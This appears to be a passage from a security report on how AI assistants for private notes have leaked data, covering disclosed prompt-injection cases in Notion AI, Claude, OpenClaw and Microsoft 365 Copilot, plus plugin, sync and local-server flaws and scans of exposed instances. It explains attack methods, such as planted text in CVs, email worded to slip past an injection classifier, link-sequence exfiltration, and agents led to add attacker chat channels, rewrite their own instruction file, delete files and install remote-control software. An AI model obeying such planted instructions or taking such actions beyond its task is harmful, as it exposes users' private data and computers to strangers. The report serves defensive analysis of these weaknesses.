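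None of these scores is a probability. On the day of publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted in the record that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could not readily automate the attack. The record has no mention of victims.

### An image that loaded before approval

Notion is an online service for notes and documents, and its assistant, Notion AI, can edit a user's pages. The report *Notion AI*, which the security company PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, describes an attack that reverses Ruth's situation. The user is hiring, and a job applicant supplies the planted text.

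A job applicant's CV contained an instruction in one-point white type on a white background, covered by a white image. The user uploaded the CV and asked Notion AI to update the notes in a hiring tracker. Following the hidden instruction, the model collected all the text in the tracker, added it to the end of a URL on the attacker's site and inserted an image with that URL into the page. The text included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

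Notion then asked the user whether to trust the external site, but it had already saved the edit. Displaying the proposed edit had also made the user's browser request the image, which sent the data out. The attacker could therefore read the tracker in the server's log whether the user accepted or rejected the edit.

Notion AI used a language model to scan uploaded documents and warn about hostile ones. PromptArmor made no serious attempt to get past the scan. It reasoned that an attacker could also manipulate the scanning model, or could put the instruction in a web page or Notion page, which Notion did not appear to scan. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence of how data could leave Notion than of how easily hostile text could get in.

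PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives such reports on behalf of software makers. Five days later HackerOne closed the report as "not applicable", apparently before anyone at Notion had seen it. Notion contacted PromptArmor on the day the report became public and had a fix running that night. PromptArmor also found that Notion's email assistant loaded images in drafts, which could leak the contents of any page the user mentioned in the request. The fix Notion confirmed covers document edits, and PromptArmor's timeline lists no fix for email.

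A similar problem affected Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that carries out office tasks. According to a May 2026 entry in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running list of such cases, the assistant could send emails to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. The data could include links that let anyone who had them download the user's files.

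### Links that spell out data

A client can refuse to load outside images with little inconvenience to the user, but an assistant that browses the web has to request pages from strangers' sites. In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), Paul describes how he used such requests to extract personal details from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Each day, Claude condenses a user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which it adds to every new conversation. It can also search the full history. Many people have told Claude about their work, health and relationships, so this memory can reveal a great deal about their private lives.

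Anthropic had anticipated the simplest attack, in which a planted instruction tells Claude to visit an address ending in Ruth's diagnosis. Claude's tool for fetching pages opened an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page the tool had already fetched linked to it. The tool would therefore block an address that Claude had composed itself, even if Claude tried to obey the instruction.

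Permission to follow links still left a way for private data to leak. A site's owner chooses its links and can see which ones a visitor follows, so the visitor's choices carry information. With two links, the model's choice could reveal whether Ruth has a medical condition. If each page offered 30 links and the model followed four in a row, its path could single out any of 30⁴ = 810,000 possibilities. The tool's rules would allow every address along the way. Paul built a site that worked this way and generated its pages as Claude requested them.

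He still had to get Claude to cooperate. Crude instructions did not work reliably, and Claude treated several of his cover stories as suspicious. He succeeded by disguising the site as a coffee shop's, behind a security check that instructed AI assistants to identify their users. Willison (2026) notes that the site showed this check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person inspecting the same address would not have seen the attack. The site's log recorded Paul's name, home town and employer. He was attacking his own account, and the conversation on his screen showed no sign of the leak.

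According to Willison, Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched. This makes Claude less useful for research that requires following links through a site. But the restriction is in the program around the model, so it applies even if Claude follows planted instructions that use a new cover story.

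The weakness was already visible in September 2025, when Anthropic released the fetching tool to developers. In the documentation, Anthropic listed previously fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses and warned of "residual risk". Willison tried the consumer app's version on the day of the release and concluded that it could not leak data, because it blocked addresses that Claude had constructed. His test was sound for the attack he tried, but ten months later Paul got data out using only addresses that his own site had supplied.

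### A document that opened a lasting channel

In the Notion and Claude cases, the attacker gets what the assistant sends during one task, but an assistant that can change its own settings can give an attacker continuing access. *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a February 2026 report by Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, showed how this could happen in OpenClaw.

In the researchers' scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer and connects it to the company's Slack messages and to Google's email, calendar and documents. The employee gives it a task involving an outside document, which opens with ordinary business text and contains a planted instruction further down. When OpenClaw reads the document, it adds a new way to receive messages, a Telegram account the attacker has already set up. OpenClaw then follows the attacker's instructions as it would its owner's.

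The researchers used this channel to list the files on the user's desktop, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. After that, they no longer needed the document or the Slack connection. They also had OpenClaw schedule a task on the computer that rewrote the file SOUL.md every two minutes. This file describes OpenClaw's character and limits, and OpenClaw adds it to the model's input in every interaction. The rewritten version included an instruction to fetch new commands from a server that the attacker controlled, so removing the Telegram account would not have ended the attack. In a further demonstration, OpenClaw installed a conventional remote-control program, which let the attacker access the computer without going through the model.

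Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, security researchers' term for one in which the victim doesn't have to open or approve anything. The employee does have to give OpenClaw a task that involves reading the document, but people install OpenClaw for tasks like this. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* also reports that the attack needs no further input from the user.

The researchers also reported that the attack required no software vulnerability. Adding a chat account, editing files and scheduling tasks are all OpenClaw features, and they worked as intended. This makes the problem harder to fix than Khoj's, where the clients had failed to clean the answer. The attack crossed the trust boundary between reading a document and changing who may give OpenClaw orders. The researchers observed no guardrails against planted instructions in their tests, and OpenClaw seemed to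 rely mainly on the model to refuse them.

Zenity's report doesn't include a response from OpenClaw's developers or a fix. Zenity gives GPT-5.2 as an example of a model an employee might use and claims that changing the model would make little difference, but it doesn't say how often the attack succeeded with any model. Zenity also withholds the wording of the planted instruction, which keeps the attack from spreading but prevents outsiders from checking how well it works.

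Other researchers reached similar results through web pages. MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, in which a hostile page led OpenClaw to run a script that planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts. By late March, OpenClaw applied countermeasures to the pages it fetched. *BrokenClaw Part 4* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports a test of them in version 2026.3.24 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A page imitated a website's notice that its content had moved, and the model followed it to further pages and eventually ran the attacker's code despite the countermeasures. The test doesn't establish whether Zenity's document would still have worked on that version, because that text reached OpenClaw by a different route.

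### Allowed addresses that pass data on

One common defence is to let a client contact only approved addresses. EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that this defence can fail. Copilot could draw on a user's email, files and chat history, and researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email from outside could make it leak this data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation". It is a form of cross-source contamination, because text from an outside sender changed what the model did with internal files.

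*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step. The attacker worded an email as a request to its human recipient to get it past a classifier that looked for instructions to the assistant. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted text led the model to put private data into a web address in its answer.

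Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but only if they were written in the common Markdown form. It missed links in another Markdown form, which puts the address separately at the end of the text. The user still had to click these links, but the client would automatically request an image written in the same form.

The content security policy then blocked the request because the attacker's site was not on its list of allowed addresses. The list did include a Microsoft Teams service that generates previews of web pages by fetching any address it receives. The researchers put the attacker's address inside a request to this service. The client sent the request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

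Aim Labs built the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. SC Media reported a severity score of 9.3 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Goldman (2025) described the attack as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral call it the first case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, though if Microsoft is right, the only people known to have extracted data with it are the researchers who found the flaw.

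The Teams service was a poor choice for the list because it forwarded requests. The Cloud Security Alliance describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used Bing's image search in the same way, after the user had clicked a link. But an allowed site doesn't have to forward anything to be useful to an attacker. Three cases that Willison lists failed for other reasons:

- The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. A request for an "image" could therefore fill in a form belonging to the attacker. Superhuman fixed this, and Willison wrote about it in January 2026.
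- Salesforce's business assistant allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added a further check on links, as Willison noted in September 2025.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that a planted instruction could make it upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key, so the files arrived in the attacker's account.

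In each case, the list correctly identified the site the client was contacting, but it could not show what the site would do with the data or who could read it afterwards. A reliable list would have to exclude any site that forwards requests or stores what strangers send, and someone would have to keep checking that the listed sites did neither. Few sites that are useful to a personal assistant searching the open web would meet that standard.

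### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five main cases. The column for the user's part leaves out setting up the product and connecting it to private data.

| Product | Source of the planted text | Data within reach | Way out | User's part | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoj | Indexed document or web page | Whatever a script in the client could read | Script in the displayed answer | Asks a question that brings in the text | Fixed in version 1.13.0 |
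| Notion AI | Hidden text in an uploaded CV | Hiring tracker, including salary expectations | Image that loaded before approval | Uploads the CV and asks for an edit | HackerOne closed the report; Notion fixed document edits on 7 January 2026 |
| Claude | Web page shown only to Claude | Details from memory, such as name, home town and employer | Sequence of links on the attacker's site | Starts a task in which Claude opens the page | Anthropic said it already knew; it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages |
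| OpenClaw | Document from outside | Files on the computer | New chat account under the attacker's control | Gives OpenClaw a task involving the document | Zenity reported no response or fix |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from outside | Email, files and chats | Image request relayed by a Teams service | Asks a work question | Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 |

In all five cases, the user did something that the product's makers would have expected and encouraged. Telling users to be careful would have helped little, except perhaps by keeping them from connecting private data at all. Four of the five products received a fix that blocked a route for data to leave the system, but none of the fixes gave the model a reliable way to recognise a stranger's instruction. An attacker who finds a new route can therefore exploit the same weakness again, as Paul found with a tool that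 already blocked the obvious one.

Microsoft, Notion and Anthropic could fix their own services for every user at once. People who host Khoj themselves have to install updates, and a user who never did so would still have the 2024 flaw.

A report of this kind shows that planted text could leak private data from a particular version of a product on a particular date. One success is enough to show this and to refute any claim that the product's defences made such a leak impossible, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. Paul mentions failed attempts but doesn't count them, and the other reports don't give the number of attempts either. An attack that works once in two tries can produce the same demonstration as one that works once in two hundred. Severity scores don't provide the success rate, because they rate how bad a successful attack would be and, in broad terms, how hard it is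 to carry out.

The reports also do not show how often criminals use these methods. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is somewhat credible, because the stolen data would have passed through a server that Microsoft runs and can inspect. There is no comparable record for a copy of Khoj or OpenClaw on a home computer. The victim may not notice the theft either. Paul's conversation looked normal, and images fail to load too often to arouse suspicion. In such cases, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

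The number of reports about a product is also a poor guide to its safety. Researchers tend to test widely used products, and they publish the attacks that succeed. A little-known plugin with no entry in the CVE list may have excellent defences, or nobody may have tested it. Some developers also decline to treat such a leak as a flaw. When a researcher reported that Google's programming tool Antigravity could leak data through images, Google at first classed this as intended behaviour, according to the researcher's account in Willison's list. Google later listed data theft by prompt injection among the tool's known issues and said it was working on a fix.

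## Disclosed cases of failure in plugins, sync and local servers

An assistant for private notes depends on software besides the model, such as a plugin, a service that syncs the vault between devices, and often a small server on the user's computer. Attackers can exploit flaws in this software, sometimes by misleading a model and sometimes without involving one. Flaws that don't involve a model are ordinary software flaws, which developers can usually fix completely.

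### What a plugin can do

Obsidian starts in restricted mode, which keeps third-party code from running, so users have to turn it off to use Copilot, Khoj or any other community plugin. On its plugin security page, Obsidian says that "due to technical limitations" it cannot reliably restrict plugins to particular permissions, so they inherit Obsidian's access. A plugin can therefore read files on the computer, connect to the internet and install other programs.

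A plugin that adds a calendar to Ruth's vault could read her diary, her tax returns in another folder and any index or transcript that her assistant keeps on disk. It would not need prompt injection because it can open the files itself. Misuse is harder to spot in an assistant plugin than in a calendar because an assistant plugin normally reads notes and sends parts of them to another computer, so anyone watching its network traffic would expect to see private text leave.

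Many assistant plugins also need an API key, a password that lets them use a model at the user's expense. Plugins have stored these keys as plain text in data.json, a settings file inside the vault, so anyone with a copy of the vault could read them. In January, Obsidian (2026) added a Keychain section for plugin secrets to its settings. According to *Obsidian Keychain* (Holloran, 2026), it gives plugins one shared place for keys, which stays on the device. This protects Ruth's keys when she shares or synchronises her vault, provided the plugin's developer uses it. It probably gives less protection against a hostile plugin on the same device, which has the same access as the plugin that owns the key.

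### Code review without a sandbox

Obsidian has tried to stop hostile plugins before people install them, rather than confining them in a sandbox while they run. A sandbox could, for example, let a plugin open notes but no other files. Until May 2026, Obsidian's staff reviewed each new plugin by hand but did not review later versions. After a harmless plugin was approved, its author, or a thief who took over the author's account, could add hostile code in an update.

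On 12 May, Obsidian's chief executive, kepano (2026), announced a new plugin review system in *The future of Obsidian plugins*. Automated software now scans every version of a plugin for malware, known vulnerabilities and poor code, and the plugin's page shows the results on a scorecard. Staff still inspect popular, featured and flagged plugins by hand. In a Hacker News thread, xz18r's *The Future of Obsidian Plugins*, kepano said the company had seven people. Coding agents had been lengthening the queue of plugin submissions, and the new system cleared more than 2,300 of them in a few days.

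The announcement also promised that, over the following months, plugins would start declaring whether they use the network, the file system or the clipboard. Some scorecards already listed what the scan had found. A Hacker News user praised one that named the only outside site a plugin might contact, github.com. Another replied that amateurs would trust github.com even though anyone can upload malware there. Lists of approved addresses have the same weakness.

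Scanning every version makes it much harder to release a hostile update undetected. A version that fails disappears from search within 24 hours, but this does not delete the copies people have already installed. Older plugins that fail have a temporary exception, for which kepano set no end date. According to the announcement, scorecards can also miss real problems or flag harmless code.

A scan also has trouble with code that a plugin builds or receives while running. One Hacker News user noted that Templater, a popular plugin, scored 92 even though its scorecard listed such code, network calls and a missing malware scan. Nothing suggests that Templater is malicious, and people install it because its templates can run code, but its high score doesn't mean its capabilities are limited.

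Disclosures inform the user but do not restrict the plugin. They would help Ruth notice a calendar plugin that asks for network access, but they would help her less in choosing an assistant, because honest and dishonest assistants would both declare that they read files and use the network. A sandbox would have a similar limit. As a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, a plugin with permission to use the network can easily abuse it, so someone still has to examine the code.

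By late November 2026, Obsidian had released several narrower protections but no sandbox. Its plugin security page now describes the scorecards but still warns that plugins inherit the program's access.

### A shared vault that ran commands

A scan of a plugin's code can't predict how somebody will configure the plugin. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the security company Elastic, described an intrusion that depended on configuration alone. Elastic labelled the campaign REF6598. Its targets worked in finance and cryptocurrency, and the attack went as follows:

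1. The attackers posed as a venture capital firm on LinkedIn, then moved the conversation to a Telegram group where several supposed partners took part.
2. They asked the target to open the firm's "management database", which was an Obsidian vault stored online, and supplied the login for it.
3. They told the target to switch on the syncing of community plugins.
4. Obsidian's sync service copied two plugins and their settings to the target's computer. One of them, Shell Commands, runs commands on the computer when Obsidian starts, when it closes or at set intervals. Its data.json file contained the attackers' commands. The other, Hider, removes parts of Obsidian's interface from view, and the attackers had turned on all its options.
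5. At the next trigger, Obsidian ran the commands. On Windows they fetched a program that loads PHANTOMPULSE, a remote-control tool that can record keystrokes, take screenshots and upload files. On a Mac they started a separate chain of scripts.

Elastic's security software noticed Obsidian launching PowerShell, a Windows command program, and blocked the attack at an early stage.

The researchers then tested how much the victim had to do. They installed Shell Commands on one computer, set it to open Notepad at startup, and connected a second computer to the same vault. The second computer received the vault's basic settings but no plugins. Sync has one switch for the list of active plugins and another for the plugins themselves. Both are off by default, and each device stores its own settings for them, so a vault's owner cannot change them from another device. When the researchers turned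 both switches on, the command ran as soon as the vault opened.

The intrusion worked because an Obsidian vault can hold plugins, which a computer runs, as well as notes, which a person reads, and the victims believed they were opening a database. It did not use an AI assistant or exploit a flaw in Obsidian. Elastic found signs that AI tools had helped to write PHANTOMPULSE, but they were not used to get it onto the computer. A recruiter could approach Ruth in much the same way, with a vault full of details about the job.

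The case still matters to anyone who runs an assistant as a plugin, because PHANTOMPULSE could have taken whatever the assistant had gathered, including an index, old conversations and keys. The assistant's settings file, data.json, poses a more direct danger. If it contains the address of the model server, an attacker who can change the file can have the notes sent to a different server. If it contains the assistant's standing instructions, the attacker can rewrite them without having to get the assistant to retrieve a malicious document.

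A misled assistant could also plant a malicious command in place of the attacker. Suppose Ruth has Shell Commands installed and her assistant may edit any file in the vault. Planted text might lead the model to write a command into the Shell Commands settings, and the plugin would run it the next time it loaded them. An assistant that can only edit files could then, in effect, run programs. Elastic did not observe this, but apart from the model, it would require only what the REF6598 attackers already used.

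Obsidian has since made such vaults somewhat safer. On 28 May 2026, it added a warning for users who choose to sync plugins through its service. In the same release, it also added a confirmation dialog that appeared before a link could make Obsidian perform an action, such as creating a note. Obsidian removed the confirmation dialog on 10 August because it confused non-technical users, according to Obsidian's *Changelog* (2026). The removal slightly weakens protection, because a link that creates a note can put a stranger's words into the vault, where an assistant may later index them.

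Releases up to late November, listed in Obsidian's *Changelog*, went further:

- A newly installed plugin no longer picks up settings that came with the vault. Obsidian keeps the old settings under another name.
- People who connect to a shared vault no longer receive its main settings, themes and keyboard shortcuts by default.
- While Obsidian asks whether the user trusts a vault's author, it holds back the vault's themes and style snippets.

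The change to plugin settings blocks an attack in which somebody leaves a hostile data.json in a vault and waits for the user to install the genuine plugin. It may not block REF6598, where the plugin and its settings arrived together through sync. The dialogs only work if the user refuses, and the REF6598 attackers had used a long conversation to prepare their targets to agree. A shared vault cannot turn off restricted mode by carrying a changed file, because Obsidian stores that setting outside the vault folder, as a reply in Obsidian Forum's *Failure to write config in app.json, no community plugins* explains.

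### Paths that lead out of the vault

Local REST API is an Obsidian plugin that runs a web server on the user's computer. Other programs can read and change notes by sending it requests, which must include a secret key.

A request identifies a note by its path, the list of folders that lead to it. In a path, two dots mean "go up to the enclosing folder", so enough of them will lead out of the vault and into the rest of the disk. A server that offers only one folder has to refuse such paths. Path traversal is an attack that gets one past the server's check.

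Local REST API checked file paths too early, according to GitLab's *GHSA-62gx-5q78-wrvx* (2026). Each request first went through Express, a software library that decided which part of the plugin would handle it. Express rejected paths that used ordinary slashes to climb out of the vault. But web addresses can also represent a slash by a short code, which Express treated as part of a file name. The plugin then turned the code into a real slash and passed the path to Obsidian without checking it again.

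A client with the key could therefore read, overwrite or delete any file that Obsidian could. Version 4.1.3 fixed the flaw, which GitLab listed on 15 July 2026. According to SecureLayer7's *obsidian-local-rest-api*, the plugin now decodes the path, works out where it leads and refuses anything outside the vault. The function for moving files already worked this way, and the new version extended the check to the other functions. Because the check applies to the final location, it doesn't matter how an attacker encodes the path.

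GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, assuming an attacker works over a network. In its demonstration, SecureLayer7 contacts the server at 127.0.0.1, the address of the user's own machine. If only programs on that machine can reach the server, the same scoring formula gives 7.8.

Both advisories treat the client as an attacker who has obtained the key. Usually the client is a program whose author decided in advance what it would request. A script that backs up Ruth's notes, for example, requests the same files from the vault every night. A model instead chooses what to request after reading text, some of which a stranger may have written. If text in a clipped web page leads the model to request a file elsewhere on the disk, the request arrives with a valid key. The server has no basis for refusing it, because the key identifies the calling program but not the person who prompted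 the request. The model is then a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who never had the key.

The model might not have to produce encoded slashes itself. Some programs encode a whole path before putting it into a web address, and such a program would have converted the model's ordinary slashes into the form that Express let through. No published attack on this plugin has used a model, so the danger is inferred from how the components interact. Under the old versions, though, Ruth could not have protected a file from a misled assistant by keeping it out of her vault. The fix restores that protection, but the assistant can still access every note in the vault.

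Two MCP servers for notes have had path traversal flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7212* (2026) lists one in notes-mcp up to version 0.1.4, with a public exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19331* (2026) lists another in bazylhorsey's obsidian-mcp-server 1.0.0, in the functions that read and write Obsidian's canvas files. An attacker needs local access to exploit this second flaw. According to the entries, neither maintainer had responded.

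### A stranger's Notion account in the index

To index a user's Notion pages, Khoj sends the user's browser to Notion, where the user approves access. Notion then sends the browser back to Khoj with a temporary code, which Khoj exchanges for access to the pages, and a value called the state. Normally, a program sets the state to a secret generated for that one attempt and checks it on return to confirm that the same person started and finished the process.

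When someone connected a Notion account, Khoj used the state value in the returning request to decide which user to connect it to. It accepted any user's ID without checking that this user had started the process, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69207* (2026). An attacker could approve access to his own Notion account, put another user's ID in the request, and replace that user's Notion connection with his own. Khoj's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.0.0-beta.23.

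The attacker first had to learn Ruth's ID, a long string that nobody could realistically guess. Khoj could reveal it if she shared a conversation containing an AI-generated image. Needing the ID makes mass attacks harder but would hardly protect someone who often shares conversations.

The swap succeeds because the service failed to keep two users' accounts separate, a mistake possible in any web service that connects to another. It does not require a model to misbehave. In an assistant, though, the swap puts an attacker's pages into Ruth's index, where they can deliver an indirect prompt injection without her having to clip a page or open a PDF. Even recording provenance might not expose the attack, because the pages would be labeled as coming from a Notion connection that Ruth had set up herself.

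INCIBE also lists unauthorised access to the victim's search index among the effects. The flaw as described lets an attacker add text to the index, but it is less clear how he would extract Ruth's notes unless that text then misled the model. The severity score of 5.4 covers the flaw in the connection and indicates little about what a planted page might do later.

### Commands hidden in addresses and contact names

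An assistant's tools often build a command or message by inserting text into a template, which can repeat the mistake behind SQL injection. If the text contains the delimiter that marks where it should end, everything after that delimiter becomes part of the surrounding command or message.

Koi Security's *PromptJacking* found this mistake in three official extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* dates the report to 5 November 2025. The extensions, which had more than 350,000 downloads, connect Claude to Apple Notes, iMessage and the Chrome browser. Each is an MCP server that Anthropic packaged for one-click installation. Unlike browser extensions, which run in a sandbox, they ran with the user's full access to the computer.

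To open a web page for Claude, the Chrome extension pasted the address between quotation marks in a command written in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs. If the address contained a quotation mark, the quoted text ended early and AppleScript treated the remaining characters as further commands, which could run any program. The Apple Notes and iMessage extensions also pasted text into commands without checking it.

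Few users would type such an address themselves. In Koi's scenario, someone asks Claude where to play padel in Brooklyn, and one of the search results is an attacker's page. The page detects Claude and shows it hidden text that recommends opening a specially written address in Chrome. Claude passes the address to the extension, and the attacker's command runs. An attack from a web page needs both a misled model and an ordinary software flaw, so fixing either one would stop it.

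Koi showed that the injection worked in each extension by running a command that created a file on the computer, but did not report how often Claude followed a hostile page. Anthropic rated the flaws as high severity, 8.9 out of 10. Koi reported them on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic finished fixing them in version 0.1.9 on 28 August. The extensions now escape special characters, marking them so that AppleScript treats them as part of the address. Koi confirmed the fixes on 19 September.

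After the repairs, the extensions still ran without a sandbox. According to TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware*, the security company LayerX later claimed that a Google Calendar event could cause Claude to run an attacker's code through its extensions, and the problem appeared unresolved. If LayerX is right, escaping input would not prevent the attack, because the model would be using powerful tools as their makers intended.

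Claude Desktop has also had a flaw in how it handled prompts from links. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* describes a link that opened the program with a prompt already written. Claude then acted on the prompt as if it came from the user, without the user's consent. Since version 1.1.2321, the user must read the prompt and press send before Claude acts on it.

OpenClaw had a comparable flaw in how it handled objects that people share in chat programs. Yohann Sillam, a researcher at the security company Imperva, examined how it passed contacts, electronic business cards and map locations to the model, and Imperva published the results in June 2026 in *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*. OpenClaw put a contact's name directly into the user's message, between angle brackets, without the markers it put around text from web pages.

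A contact's name may contain angle brackets, so an attacker could close the bracket early and add an instruction that would look to the model like part of the user's message. The user would see nothing odd, because the chat program shows only the beginning of a long name. If the recruiter sent Ruth such a contact and she forwarded it to OpenClaw and asked it to look the person up, her message would contain his instruction.

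Sillam tested this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. He planted an instruction to download a program from his server and run it, and the program created an empty file to prove it had run. The attack worked through a contact's name, a business card and the label on a map location. The model did not follow a similar instruction hidden in a picture.

Imperva suggests that models have had more training against hidden text in pictures, which researchers have often reported, than against odd contact names. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the contact attack also placed the instruction among the user's own words, which alone might explain the difference. Imperva does not give the number of attempts for any version.

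Imperva reported the problem to OpenClaw's developers before publishing, and version 2026.4.23 now sends these fields separately from the user's message, in a structure that marks them as untrusted. A name can no longer escape from its brackets, so the model receives accurate information about where the text came from, but the protection still depends on the model treating that text as untrusted. The Hacker News (2026), a news site unrelated to the forum, reported the fix together with a phishing weakness that the security company Varonis had found in OpenClaw. No patch fixes the phishing weakness, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

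OpenClaw had an earlier, similar flaw in its handling of Slack, the workplace chat service. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), versions up to 2026.2.2 could put a Slack channel's topic or description into the system prompt. Version 2026.2.3 fixed this. In both cases, a programmer had to decide which part of the input a small field belonged in, and an assistant that connects to many services requires many such decisions. Imperva observed similar handling in other assistants, which it did not name.

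### Where a better model would help

The table separates failures that need a misled model from those that don't.

| Case | Boundary that failed | Part played by a misled model | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF6598 | Between notes and code that runs | None; the attackers persuaded a person | No flaw to fix; Obsidian added warnings and safer defaults |
| Local REST API | Between the vault and the rest of the disk | None if the attacker has the key; could act for one who lacks it | Version 4.1.3 |
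| notes-mcp | Between the permitted folder and the rest of the disk | Not required; could supply the path | None listed |
| obsidian-mcp-server (bazylhorsey) | Between the vault and the rest of the disk | Not required; could supply the path | None listed |
| Khoj's Notion connection | Between two users' accounts | None for the swap; possible target afterwards | Version 2.0.0-beta.23 |
| Claude Desktop extensions | Between an address or other text and the command around it | Required for an attack from a web page | Version 0.1.9 |
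| OpenClaw message objects | Between a stranger's text and the user's message | Required | Version 2026.4.23 |

A model that never obeyed planted text would not have protected the REF6598 victims or stopped anyone from replacing a Khoj user's Notion account. Tests that count how often a model follows hostile instructions cannot detect such problems. An ordinary code audit can find a missing path check or an unescaped quotation mark, and a developer can then show that the fix works for every input of that kind. In the OpenClaw case, an audit can confirm that contact names reach the model with the right label, but only tests of the model can show how well the label works.

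Users still have to install these fixes. Since January 2026, Obsidian has had a setting that checks for plugin updates every three days, which would alert a user of Local REST API to the new version. The setting doesn't cover MCP servers installed separately. Anyone running notes-mcp or bazylhorsey's obsidian-mcp-server would have to learn of the flaw some other way and, with no fix to install, either remove the server or run it under an account that can open only the notes.

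## What has been observed in real use

Most of the attacks described so far are researchers' demonstrations. Evidence about ordinary use comes mainly from people who scan the internet for exposed assistants, examine add-ons, search web pages for planted instructions or ask users about their habits.

### Assistants open to the internet

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer, but some users open it to the internet. In February 2026, The Decoder reported that a simple scan had found 954 instances with open gateway ports, many without authentication. A stranger who reaches an instance without authentication can ask the assistant for the user's diary directly, without having to plant an instruction.

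Companies that routinely scan the internet found many more at about the same time. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a search for the title of OpenClaw's control page found 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January. The search used two of the project's earlier names, so it would have missed any copy whose page had a newer title. The security company Bitsight counted more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. That is about 1.4 instances per address, so these counts can't be read directly as numbers of computers or people.

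By late March, counts of internet-facing OpenClaw instances were further apart. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000, over 15,000 of them open to known attacks that run code remotely. Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to a post on longform.social. The Censys figure is easier to interpret because the company identified OpenClaw by details of its responses, such as their headers, whereas an open port alone could belong to another program.

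In the most recent count, Censys found over 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios article from 13 October. That is fewer than in March, despite the rapid growth the project claimed in July. Users may have become more careful, or Censys may have changed its method.

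Most of these counts do not show how many instances lacked a password, since a control page can have a recognisable title and still require a login. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites more direct evidence from the security journalist Brian Krebs. In March 2026, he reported that hundreds of exposed administrative pages were leaking complete configuration files, including API keys and the credentials that connect OpenClaw to other services.

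Some owners expose an assistant deliberately, while others do so by mistake, for example when setting up cloud hosting or Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. A less obvious mistake can involve a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests at a public address and passes them to another program. Suppose Ruth runs one on the same computer as her assistant so that she can reach the assistant securely from her phone. When a stranger visits the public address, the proxy forwards the request to the assistant from 127.0.0.1, the computer's own address, and the assistant treats it as local. If the assistant skips the password check for local requests, it lets the stranger in.

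The proxy can attach the visitor's real address to each request, but the assistant has to be set to check it. The assistant must also accept the address only from the proxy, because a visitor could attach a false one. Requiring a password for every connection avoids the problem.

Exposure also does not prove harm. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 instances it found (1.4%) to earlier breaches, but this does not show that OpenClaw caused them or that anyone took private notes. The company also called 63% of the deployments vulnerable but tied only 1,493 to known vulnerabilities, so the larger figure presumably reflects a broader test. Scans also miss assistants that accept only local connections, such as the one on Ruth's laptop, which the recruiter's PDF could still reach.

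### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can install skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell the model how to do a task. Many come from a public collection called ClawHub. In early 2026, Koi Security, which had earlier found the flaws in Claude Desktop's extensions, reported 341 malicious skills. The report's title attributes the discovery to "the bot they were targeting", which suggests that an AI agent did at least some of the searching.

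Malicious skills were still turning up in June. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a further group that included two Mac infostealers, which are programs that collect passwords and other private data.

These findings are better evidence of criminal intent than a count of open ports, because somebody has to write and publish a malicious skill. They are weaker evidence of the danger to a typical user, which also depends on the size of the collection and how many people install the malicious skills. In a collection of 1,000 skills, 341 malicious ones would be about a third, but in a collection of 10,000 they would be only 3.4%. One popular malicious skill could do more damage than hundreds that nobody installs.

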